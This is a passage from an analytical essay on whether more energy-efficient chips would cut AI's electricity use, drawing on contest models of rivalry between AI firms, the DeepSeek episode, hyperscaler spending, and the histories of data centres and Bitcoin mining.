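Software is the other cost. Rewriting a program is worthwhile only if the program uses enough machine time. Frontier costs roughly $130 million a year, counting electricity and its purchase price spread over five years, so a project with 1% of the machine uses about $1.3 million of computing a year. A chip that halved this cost would save about $650,000 a year, enough to pay perhaps three programmers. The scientists wouldn't receive that money, because they get their machine time free. They benefit by getting more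 results from the same hours, and Oak Ridge employs specialists who help them adapt their programs. LineShine avoids part of the cost of rewriting, because programs written for ordinary processors can run on it without a GPU version.

AI firms can spread the cost of adapting software to new hardware over much more computing than government laboratories can, because many of their models share the same basic structure and one model may occupy a large share of a firm's chips. In Epoch AI's cost model, 100 MW of computing costs about $850 million a year, so a chip that is 10% cheaper to use would save $85 million a year. AI firms should therefore move to unfamiliar hardware faster than laboratories do.

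But the saving has to be in money. Few firms would rewrite their software and take on a new supplier for the 3.5% that an ordinary AI buyer saves when a chip's only advantage is halving energy use. A buyer whose grid connection is already at full capacity has far more to gain, but would keep drawing all the power it could get. The most energy-efficient chips are therefore most likely to go first to sites like these, where they will reduce electricity use least.

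### Did deals for non-GPU chips replace GPUs?

Companies described several large deals in megawatts or gigawatts. In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced 10 GW of OpenAI-designed chips, to be installed by the end of 2029. That month Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and expected them to provide well over 1 GW of capacity in 2026. In January 2026 OpenAI announced 750 MW of Cerebras wafer-scale systems, arriving in stages through 2028.

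A buyer that orders computing capacity in megawatts has already fixed its maximum power use. If the supplier's next chip is twice as efficient, the buyer gets twice the computing from the same order. But the contract may actually specify a sum of money or a number of chips, with megawatts used only as a convenient description. It is unclear from the announcements which terms apply.

OpenAI presented the Cerebras systems as an addition to its GPUs that would give quick responses. When it released its first model on them in February 2026, it still described GPUs as the foundation of its training and inference. The Cerebras order was an eighth the size of the 6 GW of GPUs that OpenAI had agreed to buy from AMD in October 2025. Anthropic likewise kept using Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's chips alongside Google's.

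These statements don't show what OpenAI would have done without Cerebras. It might have put 750 MW of GPUs in the same buildings instead, in which case the wafer-scale chips left its electricity use about the same. The chips could have raised electricity use if their faster answers attracted customers who would not otherwise have come, or if Cerebras could deliver systems when GPUs were sold out.

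None of the three deals involves analogue or optical computing. The TPUs and the Broadcom chips are digital processors for low-precision matrix arithmetic, like the GPUs they compete with, and buyers don't necessarily choose them for energy efficiency. At Anthropic's New Carlisle site, for example, Anthropic and Amazon accepted the higher power draw of Amazon's less efficient Trainium processors. That can make sense for a buyer whose main expense is hardware, if the chips are cheap enough or arrive sooner.

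## Does competition between AI firms turn savings into more computing?

An AI firm that buys cheaper, more efficient chips could train the same models as before and keep the savings as profit. The common argument against this is that rivals would put their savings into larger models and take its customers, so every firm has to spend what it saves. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that AI firms regularly find ways to train an equally good model for less, and that they respond by spending "more, not less" on training.

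Amodei's reason is that smarter models are extremely valuable, which would be true even for a firm without rivals. In his example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. As with the returns that Wiesner and colleagues describe, a firm that values every point equally would respond to an efficiency gain by getting a better model for the same money. It would spend more only if the later points were worth more than the earlier ones, so the example supports a weaker conclusion than Amodei's.

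### A contest for a fixed prize

Rivalry is a separate reason to spend. Economists often study it with a model that *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) traces to Gordon Tullock's work of 1980. Several players spend money to win a prize, and each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives the general form, in which players may have different costs and value the prize differently. Here, n identical firms buy computing at price p to win a prize V, such as the profits of having the leading model. If firm i buys xᵢ and all the firms together buy X, its expected profit is

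V × (xᵢ ÷ X) − p × xᵢ

One more unit of computing raises the firm's chance of winning by (X − xᵢ) ÷ X². The firm keeps buying until that gain, multiplied by the prize, equals the price:

V × (X − xᵢ) ÷ X² = p

Since the firms are identical, each buys X ÷ n. Substituting this and multiplying both sides by X gives

total spending = p × X = V × (n − 1) ÷ n

The right-hand side does not depend on the price, so if the price of computing halves, the firms buy twice as much for the same total spending. The price elasticity of demand is therefore exactly 1. The table shows the result for a prize of $100 billion.

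| Number of firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 3 | $22 billion | $67 billion | $11 billion |
| 5 | $16 billion | $80 billion | $4 billion |
| 10 | $9 billion | $90 billion | $1 billion |

Suppose five firms compete and the price of computing halves. Each firm still spends $16 billion, buys twice as much computing and has the same one-in-five chance of winning. A firm that kept its old amount of computing would spend only $8 billion, but its chance would fall to one in nine and its expected profit from $4 billion to $3.1 billion. If all five kept their old amounts, each would expect to make $12 billion, but this would be unstable because any one of them could raise its expected profit to about $19 billion by tripling its computing.

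A firm loses by keeping its savings while its rivals spend theirs, as the common argument holds. But when the firms compete for a fixed prize, together they spend no more than before. Recent AI hardware has offered about the same watts per dollar from year to year, so constant spending means roughly constant power. This competition therefore produces a rebound of about 100%, as a laboratory's fixed budget does.

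A different model leads to the same result. In *Search Contests* (2026), players pay for repeated random tries and stop when they have a good enough result, much as a laboratory might repeat training experiments. Their total spending equals the sum of the prizes minus the last-place prize multiplied by the number of players. The cost of a try doesn't affect this total, as long as a try is cheap enough to be worth making. Bitcoin miners compete in nearly the way Tullock's model describes, for rewards that Bitcoin's rules set in advance.

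### When does rivalry raise spending?

More firms or a larger prize would raise total spending. But spending can never exceed the prize, so with five firms already competing, new ones could raise the total by at most a quarter. The quarterly capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta has more than tripled since 2024, so in this model the firms must also now expect a much larger prize.

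Better hardware could itself enlarge the prize, for example by making AI agents cheap enough to do work that nobody would have given them before. *Crowdsourcing with Tullock contests* (2017) studies contests in which the prize depends on what the winner contributes. A simple version for AI makes the prize proportional to X^b, where b is between 0 and 1. The elasticity then becomes

ε = 1 ÷ (1 − b)

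If b is 0.25, ten times as much computing makes the prize 1.8 times as large, and the elasticity is 1.33. When the hardware cost and energy of a calculation both fall tenfold, electricity use rises to about 2.2 times its earlier level. Nobody has measured b for AI. The prize also grows for reasons unrelated to chips, such as better algorithms, so we can't infer b from a rise in spending.

The result also depends on how computing affects a firm's chance of winning. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) models contests in which effort and luck decide who wins, and the cost of effort rises with its square. Halving that cost at every level of effort doubles what each contestant spends. If the quality of an AI model grew with the square root of its computing, this would mean an elasticity of 2. If quality grows with the logarithm of computing, as in Amodei's illustration, only the ratio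 between the firms' computing matters, and spending again doesn't depend on the price. AI developers' reports about training are closer to the logarithm, which favours an elasticity near 1.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Efficiency gains also affect leaders and followers differently. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine cheaper hardware and better algorithms into one measure, the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training. When it improves, two things happen:

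- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- The performance effect: a given amount of money buys a better model. The developers with the most money therefore reach new capabilities first, and usually stay ahead of the followers.

The basic version of this model holds every developer's spending constant. If watts per dollar also stay constant, the largest system becomes faster but draws roughly the same power. Pilz, Heim and Brown later drop the assumption of constant spending because the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The largest system therefore grows because the leaders decide to spend more,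 which the performance effect can encourage but doesn't guarantee.

The access effect mainly changes total spending on training. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run and efficiency then improves tenfold. Twenty companies that couldn't have afforded $1 billion can now train an equally good model for $100 million each. If all of them do, total spending triples while the largest run stays the same size. If they would have spent that $100 million on weaker models anyway, the efficiency gain doesn't change the total. Many followers also don't need to train a model, because they can pay for access to a leader's model or download one whose developer has released it. They then add to electricity use through inference.

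The size of the largest system and total computing could also diverge if the leaders hit a performance ceiling. Handwritten-digit classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement hardly matters. Once a task reaches that point, leaders gain little from a larger system, while followers keep catching up. But a tiny lead is worth a lot where customers pay to be better than an opponent, as in financial trading or litigation, so firms there have reason to keep competing even if their models barely improve.

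### DeepSeek and the January 2025 panic

DeepSeek provided the most prominent test of how firms respond to an efficiency gain. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimated the cost of training the V3 model at $5.576 million. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and the company assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The estimate excluded earlier research and trial runs. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and claimed it was as effective as OpenAI's o1 (Rogelberg, 2025, *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*).

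Investors first concluded that AI firms would need fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17%, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The same article put DeepSeek's saving in hardware cost at 11-fold. If investors valued Nvidia in proportion to its future sales and expected the whole industry to become 11 times as efficient, a 17% fall implies that they thought the elasticity was about 0.92. If they expected an industry-wide gain of only 1.5-fold, the figure is about 0.54.

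Executives told investors that cheaper computing would increase demand for it rather than reduce it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" on X, as Barchart reports. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, wrote that making computing dramatically cheaper "will expand the market for it" (Fortune (2025) quotes both men). Nadella had an interest in saying so, since Microsoft sells computing and its shares were falling. He also had some evidence, because Microsoft had kept expanding even as its price-performance for inference typically more than doubled with each hardware generation and improved more than tenfold with each model generation.

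Amodei thought people panicked because they misread the gain. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. V3 was perhaps half as good on the same scale as American models about a year old, so an eightfold lower training cost would have been on trend. He also pointed to reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 chips, worth roughly $1 billion, which would make the 2,048 used for V3 about 4% of its total. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he predicted that several companies would soon produce models of V3's quality very cheaply (the access effect) while several, probably including DeepSeek, spent much more on stronger ones (the performance effect).

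Spending rose, as the executives had said it would. Within days Meta and Microsoft repeated plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure that year, according to Blockworks. The four largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure averaged roughly $60 billion a quarter in 2024. It reached about $97 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $202 billion a year later, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies reported in ANI's *AI investment cycle may have peaked, Jefferies warns* (2026).

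This is good evidence against the prediction that DeepSeek's methods would shrink spending, but weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox. If Amodei was right about the trend, firms had already planned for gains of this size, and the surprise was mostly that a Chinese company had achieved one. The large firms also all heard the news at the same time and all raised spending. There are no unaffected firms to compare them with, so we can't tell whether they would have spent more or less if training had stayed expensive.

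### Few owners and shared suppliers

Concentration in the industry could weaken the race. Five American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing, and in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States hosts about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. In the contest model, however, having fewer firms lowers total spending only modestly. Going from ten firms to five lowers it from 90% of the prize to 80%, and even two firms spend half the prize. The model also predicts that two or more firms will put all the savings from cheaper computing into more computing.

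Concentration would matter more if the few remaining firms could agree to hold back, as in the example where each of five firms makes $12 billion instead of $4 billion. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit their output. Firms that own computing hardware can also earn money from their rivals' spending on computing, as Google does by renting its chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's own.

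The suppliers are even more concentrated than the buyers. Epoch AI estimates cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* put Nvidia's chips at 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's at 25.4%. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals.

Competitors that share a supplier all get each improvement. In the contest model, if only one of two rivals could buy computing at half the price, total spending would fall from 50% of the prize to 44%, because the other firm would buy less and the favored firm could then win with less. Spending doesn't fall this way when both firms buy the same new chip.

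Competition between AI firms can also raise chip prices, because the firms share suppliers. If the industry can deliver only a fixed number of chips this year, a larger prize makes firms bid more for each chip, and power use doesn't rise until factories produce more. Prices in 2026 fit this pattern. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that customers renewing rentals of its older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, while token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May (Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026)). The fall in token prices despite higher chip rents suggests that better software, or thinner margins for the firms selling tokens, made tokens cheaper while total demand for chips kept growing. Kress has a reason to stress strong demand, but renewed contracts are stronger evidence than a forecast.

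Models that are good enough for most work could reduce what a firm gains from having the best one. In Ramp's data, businesses are already moving away from the most expensive models, and the largest spenders cut what they paid per employee in August 2026. The hyperscalers still raised their capital expenditure that quarter. They may be building for gains they expect several years from now, or they may not yet have reacted to their customers' behavior.

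### Calls to slow down

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the stage that builds a model's basic abilities, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that customers could still use the current models. Mathur notes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading American firms are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay is therefore a real sacrifice for a company competing with them.

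The six-week delay has little effect on electricity use. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and 27% of that went to serving paid use, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The rest paid for training, research, free users and other costs, at about $250 million a week. Stopping all of it for six weeks would save about $1.5 billion, less than 1% of the four largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure in the third quarter. Anthropic's computing bill has probably grown since June, but pretraining one model is only part of that bill. Smaller research runs are continuing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and a training run that starts in January still uses its electricity then.

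A rule that bound every firm could do much more, because in the contest model it could let them all hold back without any of them losing its share. Amodei wants federal legislation that would require risk assessments before training, let regulators block dangerous models and control the pace of development. Hours after his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. In September, President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, citing the American lead over China (Insider Monkey's *Donald Trump Rejects Calls For AI Slowdown*). A law that slowed training would not limit inference, so firms might move their chips to serving customers and keep drawing the same power.

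### Has anything reduced spending so far?

Total spending had not visibly fallen by early December 2026. The four largest hyperscalers all raised capital expenditure in the September quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?*. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October rose 103% from a year earlier, to $115.8 billion.

Nvidia's forecast gives a faint sign of slower growth. It expects about $130 billion in revenue in the following quarter, but that quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, whereas its data-centre revenue had risen 21% over the previous quarter. This may not mean demand is weakening, because companies often forecast cautiously and a shortage of chips would also limit sales.

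Investors' doubts are more likely to slow spending on computing than concentration, shared suppliers or voluntary pauses. The research firm Gartner expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue, according to *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026). Firms in the contest model never knowingly spend more than the prize. If Gartner is right, they either have overestimated the prize or are counting on revenue after 2030. Jefferies wrote in November that the investment cycle "may have peaked", although analysts still expected the four largest hyperscalers to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027.

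Any cut in investment would take time to show up in the power figures. Projects run for years, so the consultancy Capital Economics expects a retreat in AI investment to slow American growth without causing a recession, provided demand for AI services stays firm (EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026)). Firms that stopped racing now would still have sites under construction that are due to open through 2028.

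## Do cloud computing and Bitcoin mining predict AI better?

Government laboratories have no paying customers, and they take years to budget for and build a response to a rival's new machine. Data centres and Bitcoin mining faced commercial pressure much sooner. Cloud firms and ordinary companies ran data centres to make money, and Bitcoin miners compete for a prize that anyone with the right machines can try to win. If selling computing for profit were enough to turn better chips into higher electricity use, data centres should have used more electricity as chips improved in the 2010s.

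### The flat decade

Cloud computing and Bitcoin mining show close to the opposite. In *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020), Jonathan Koomey summarises a study he wrote with Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi and two others. They estimated that the world's data centres used 194 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018. Over the same period, the number of virtual machines doing customers' work (compute instances) rose 6.5-fold, storage capacity rose 26-fold and data traffic rose 11-fold.

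Masanet and colleagues traced the savings to several causes:

- Consolidation. A company's own server often ran one program and sat idle most of the day, yet drew nearly as much power as a busy one. Virtual machines let one server run many programs. The number of servers per workload fell to a fifth, so 30% more servers handled all the extra work.
- Cooling. Engineers measure overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity a whole site uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Average PUE fell by 25%. Without that fall, the same equipment would have needed about 273 TWh in 2018.
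- Better hardware. The energy a server needs for a given amount of computing fell to a quarter, and the energy a storage drive needs per terabyte to about a tenth.

These savings overlap, because a faster processor also lets one server replace several.

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has followed American data centres for longer. In the table, the 2014 figure comes from a Berkeley Lab summary, those for 2006, 2018 and 2023 come from *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), and the last two come from *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026).

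| Year | US data-centre electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 61 |
| 2014 | 58 |
| 2018 | 76 |
| 2023 | 176 |
| 2024 | 192 |
| 2030 (reference case) | 649 |

Electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, then levelled off. The 2026 report also lowered the estimates for recent years. It puts growth from 2023 to 2024 at 14%, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023.

It is less certain that data centers' energy use stayed flat for a decade worldwide than that it did in the United States. *How much energy do data centers use?* reviewed 258 published estimates and found that only two research groups had produced credible global models. For 2020, one group estimated 196 TWh and the other 400 TWh. The American series can't confirm the flat global one, because several of the same researchers produced both with the same method. They multiply equipment shipments by estimates of each device's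 power draw, so an error in the shipment or power figures would affect both series.

### Which savings could happen only once?

Moving work out of inefficient server rooms was mostly a one-time gain. According to Shehabi and colleagues, companies' internal data centres used over 60% of American server electricity in 2014 and nearly 10% in 2023.

Cooling savings are also limited, because PUE can't fall below 1. Smith and colleagues put the average at 1.145 for American sites serving AI in 2024, with a forecast of 1.136 for 2030. At the 2024 average, perfect cooling and power distribution would save at most 13% of these sites' electricity.

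AI operators may still have room for their own version of consolidation, doing the same work on fewer servers. They need enough inference servers for the busiest hour, so the servers are underused the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues assume that inference servers reach only 20% average utilisation by 2030, compared with 80% for training servers, and that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power. If a working server draws about 70% of its rated power, doing the same work on half as many servers at 40% utilisation would cut the electricity per answer by a third. Operators could raise utilisation by offering half-price service to customers who can wait, or by serving customers in other time zones. However, the 20% utilisation figure comes from industry experts, not measurements, and it implies that inference servers average about 30% of rated power, far below the 71% that Epoch AI assumes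 for a typical AI site.

Better chips are the only large recurring source of energy savings, and AI has had them too. Masanet and colleagues found that energy per compute instance fell about 20% a year, a 1.25-fold annual gain in efficiency. Leading AI systems gained 1.34-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The two measures differ, but they give no sign that cloud computing's energy use stayed flat because its efficiency improved unusually fast. The number of compute instances grew only about 26% a year, almost exactly as fast as efficiency, whereas the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025.

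### Why did use rise again?

AI servers account for more than half of the rise in American server electricity use. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that servers used about 30 TWh in 2014 and nearly 100 TWh in 2023. Use by AI servers with graphics chips grew from less than 2 TWh in 2017 to more than 40 TWh in 2023. Use by conventional servers roughly doubled, from 30 TWh to nearly 60, so server electricity use would have risen even without AI.

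Almost nobody extrapolating from the flat years would have predicted this increase. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report had a "Current Trends" scenario in which US data centers' electricity use stayed constant through 2020, and other scenarios in which efficiency measures reduced it. Actual use from 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of them. The report modelled the equipment in detail, but its scenarios left out a new kind of demand.

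World data center electricity use has risen quickly since then. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that it reached about 415 TWh in 2024, after growing 12% a year since 2017. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the total at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030. By November 2026 the agency had raised its 2030 projection to 1,000 TWh, with about 75% of the increase coming from sites designed for AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

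AI's present share is harder to estimate. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused sites to triple between 2025 and 2030. If those sites also account for three quarters of the total increase, they must have used roughly 175 to 195 TWh in 2025, or 36% to 40% of the total. This is a rough inference from two editions of the IEA's projections, and it only approximates AI's share because AI-focused sites also do other work and ordinary data centres run some AI. Rottenberg and colleagues add that studies define AI differently and that operators publish little about which tasks use the electricity.

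IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity that year, although energy per AI task was falling at a rate "unprecedented in energy history". The trade publication Enlit gives the IEA's figures as a fall of at least tenfold a year in energy per task and a 50% rise in electricity use at AI-focused sites. If the energy needed for every task had fallen tenfold and nothing else had changed, those sites would have done about 15 times as many tasks. The real number is probably lower, because people also moved to more demanding uses.

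Forecasters disagree about how long this will last. Smith and colleagues' reference case for the United States in 2030 is 649 TWh, with a full range of 521 to 843 TWh. The reference case is about one and a half times the IEA's earlier projection, a gap they attribute to different assumptions about how many servers manufacturers will ship. Both forecasts therefore depend mainly on future purchases, which chip efficiency doesn't determine.

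### Why don't better chips cut Bitcoin's electricity use?

Bitcoin miners use computers to guess a number that lets them add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. Each guess produces a hash, a fixed-length code, and the first miner whose hash meets the network's requirement receives new coins. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of all the hashes. Bitcoin's rules fix the number of coins per block, and about every two weeks its software adjusts the difficulty of guessing so that a block takes ten minutes on average. So faster machines can't produce more coins for miners as a group.

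Suppose a new machine halves both the energy and the hardware cost of a hash:

1. One miner buys the machine and can make twice as many hashes for the same money. Its share of the coins rises and so does its profit.
2. The total number of hashes rises, so the software makes the puzzle harder. Miners with old machines now win fewer coins for the same electricity bill.
3. Some of them shut down, and others buy the new machine. Each purchase adds hashes and makes the puzzle harder again.
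4. Miners stop adding machines when the cost of hashing has absorbed the reward. The network then makes twice as many hashes with the same amount of electricity as before.

Bitcoin mining's electricity use can dip if old machines shut down before new ones arrive. In the long run it depends on the value of the coins being competed for, because miners' total spending doesn't change when computing gets cheaper.

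The table shows what this meant at the last three "halvings", when Bitcoin's rules cut the number of new coins per block in half. Revenue is the annual value of new coins at roughly the price on that date, excluding transaction fees. Machine efficiency is the rated efficiency of a leading model from Bitmain, a large manufacturer. The last column shows how much electricity the revenue would buy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price in Shehabi and colleagues' scenario.

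| Date | Coins per block | Coin price | Machine (joules per trillion hashes) | Revenue per year | Electricity it would buy (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | 12.5 | $650 | 98 | $0.43 billion | 9 |
| May 2020 | 6.25 | $8,600 | 29.5 | $2.8 billion | 56 |
| April 2024 | 3.125 | $64,000 | 17.5 | $10.5 billion | 210 |

Energy per hash fell more than fivefold, while the electricity that miners could afford rose about 25-fold. The last column is a rough upper limit, since miners also have to pay for machines and buildings.

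Estimates of actual use also rose steeply, though they are uncertain. Shehabi and colleagues calculate that American mining used roughly 90 to 250 times as much electricity in 2024 as at the start of 2016. Part of that growth came from mining that moved to the United States after China banned it in 2021. In their calculation, the American share of the world's hashes rises from 6% to about 35% after the ban. Dividing by the increase in share leaves a rise of about 15- to 43-fold.

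Shehabi and colleagues also cite a US Energy Information Administration survey of American mining sites, which implies that they used about 70 TWh in 2023. If that was 35% of the world total, the total would be about 200 TWh. This is probably too high, because paying for that much electricity would leave miners little money for machines.

In a regression by Shehabi and colleagues, Bitcoin's price explains about 86% of the variation in American mining's electricity use, and a $1,000 rise in the price is associated with about 0.7 TWh more use a year. The fit overstates how well price predicts use, since miners moved from China to the United States during a price boom. The study also estimates electricity use rather than measuring it. Its estimates assume that miners run whichever machines are profitable, so they partly depend on the price.

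Mining responds less to price than the contest model predicts. With a fixed number of coins, a 1% higher price should eventually mean 1% more spending and, if electricity keeps the same share of costs, 1% more electricity. Papp and colleagues, whose research the Berkeley Lab team cites, found that a 1% higher price raised mining's carbon emissions by about 0.7% in the short run and 0.33% to 0.40% in the long run. A plausible reason is that miners first switch on old, inefficient machines when the price rises, and later spend more of the reward on efficient ones.

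### A fixed prize or something to sell?

The contest alone doesn't keep electricity use constant. In the steps above, hardware also became cheaper. If a new machine only halves the energy per hash, and electricity is 80% of a miner's costs, the cost of a hash falls 40%. For the same money, miners make 67% more hashes and use 17% less electricity. If AI firms competed in the same way but electricity were 7% of their costs, the same saving would cut their electricity use by 48%. Bitcoin is therefore a poor guide to how a chip that only saves energy would affect AI's electricity use.

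AI firms also sell their output, whereas nobody buys hashes. Hull and Sattath compare the two cases directly by considering miners who earn their reward for useful work, such as the matrix multiplications in AI, instead of hashing. These miners would still collect the reward, but competition would make them pass it on to buyers of the useful work as a discount.

In their main example, customers spend $1 on useful computing and miners spend a 25-cent reward on hashing, and all of this money goes to electricity. After the change, the 25 cents subsidises useful computing instead. With a demand elasticity of 3, the price of useful computing falls by a sixth and customers buy 50% more. Electricity spending rises from $1.25 to $1.50, although all the hashing has stopped. Electricity spending would fall if the elasticity were below 1.25.

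The result reverses for realistic AI costs. Hull and Sattath show that when the reward is small, it holds only if the elasticity exceeds electricity's share of mining costs divided by its share of the cost of useful work. With their illustrative 80% for mining and Epoch AI's 7% for AI, the threshold is about 11, far above any estimate of the elasticity of demand for AI. A dollar spent on AI instead of hashing would buy much less electricity and many more chips.

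Some computing work has no private buyers. One cryptocurrency rewards miners for finding patterns of prime numbers, which may interest mathematicians but which nobody buys individually. Better hardware therefore doesn't lower a price and attract more demand, so the reward determines how much work miners do. A government laboratory that gives computing time away is in nearly the same position. AI firms, by contrast, both compete for a lead over rivals and sell to customers who buy more when prices fall.

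### Where the comparisons break down

| | Government supercomputers | Data centres, 2010–2018 | Bitcoin mining | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | More requests than machine time, but no price | Compute instances grew 26% a year | Nobody wants the hashes themselves | Computing stock tripled in 2025 |
| Funding | Mostly legislatures | Customers and the companies that used them | New coins and fees | Customers, lenders and shareholders |
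| Rivalry | Between countries, over years | For customers | For a prize that chips don't enlarge | For customers and the best model |
| Efficiency gains left | Better chips, but less for programs limited by memory | Better chips; most consolidation is over | Better chips | Better chips and software, and possibly busier inference servers |
| Electricity | About 12% a year for the leading machine | 6% in eight years | Rose with the value of the coins | 50% at AI-focused sites in 2025 |

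Cloud computing resembles AI most closely in its customers. It would be the better guide if AI's growth slowed to the pace of its efficiency gains, about 34% a year for hardware. But cloud firms were partly replacing inefficient server rooms, while most AI sites serve new demand. Frontier AI has little old equipment it could shut down to offset that growth. Some customers are moving from large models to small ones, which could have a similar effect, though running a smaller model on the same chips saves electricity only if the operator doesn't sell the freed computing time to someone else.

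Bitcoin mining is most like AI in its rivalry. The main difference is that a better AI chip could increase the value of what firms are competing for, whereas a better mining machine doesn't make a coin more valuable. Miners can also switch off their machines within minutes when the price falls, while AI firms have customers to serve and long leases to pay.

Neither cloud computing nor Bitcoin mining shows what happens when investors pay for years of construction before customers arrive. The telecom companies of the late 1990s are a closer match in that respect, and they had a third outcome, in which construction collapsed while existing networks kept running.

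The industries differ in four ways and there are only three histories, so several explanations fit equally well. The cases aren't independent either, because cloud firms, laboratories and miners all benefited from the same advances in chip manufacturing. People also choose these examples knowing how they turned out. Someone who expects AI's electricity use to level off can cite data centres from 2010 to 2018, while someone who expects it to keep rising can cite the same industry from 2000 to 2005, when American data centres' use doubled, or from 2014 to 2023, when it tripled.
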